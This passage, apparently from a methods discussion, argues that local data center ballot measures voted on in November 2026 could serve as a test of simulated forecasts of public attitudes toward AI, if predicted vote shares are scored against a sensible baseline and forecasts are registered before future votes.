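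Votes on data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, are the closest thing to an official result on public attitudes toward AI. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data center measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) names one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. No published study seems to have simulated these votes or those on other ballot measures.

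These local ballot measures would make a good test if the researcher scored the predicted vote shares. Scoring only the predicted winners would show nothing, because a forecast that the industry loses everywhere would have been right almost every time. With dozens of contests on the same day, a researcher could separate a bias shared by all the forecasts from errors about particular towns, as with the 14 Senate races. The simulation would have to beat a baseline such as the average result of the other measures, adjusted for how each town usually votes.

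The November results are already public, so it would be better to register forecasts for the next round of measures. Small towns will be hard to forecast, because census data do little to distinguish one from another and turnout in local votes varies a lot.

Even an accurate forecast of votes on data centers would be only a limited measure of attitudes toward AI. Opponents of data centers talk about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a person can vote against a nearby data center while using a chatbot every day.
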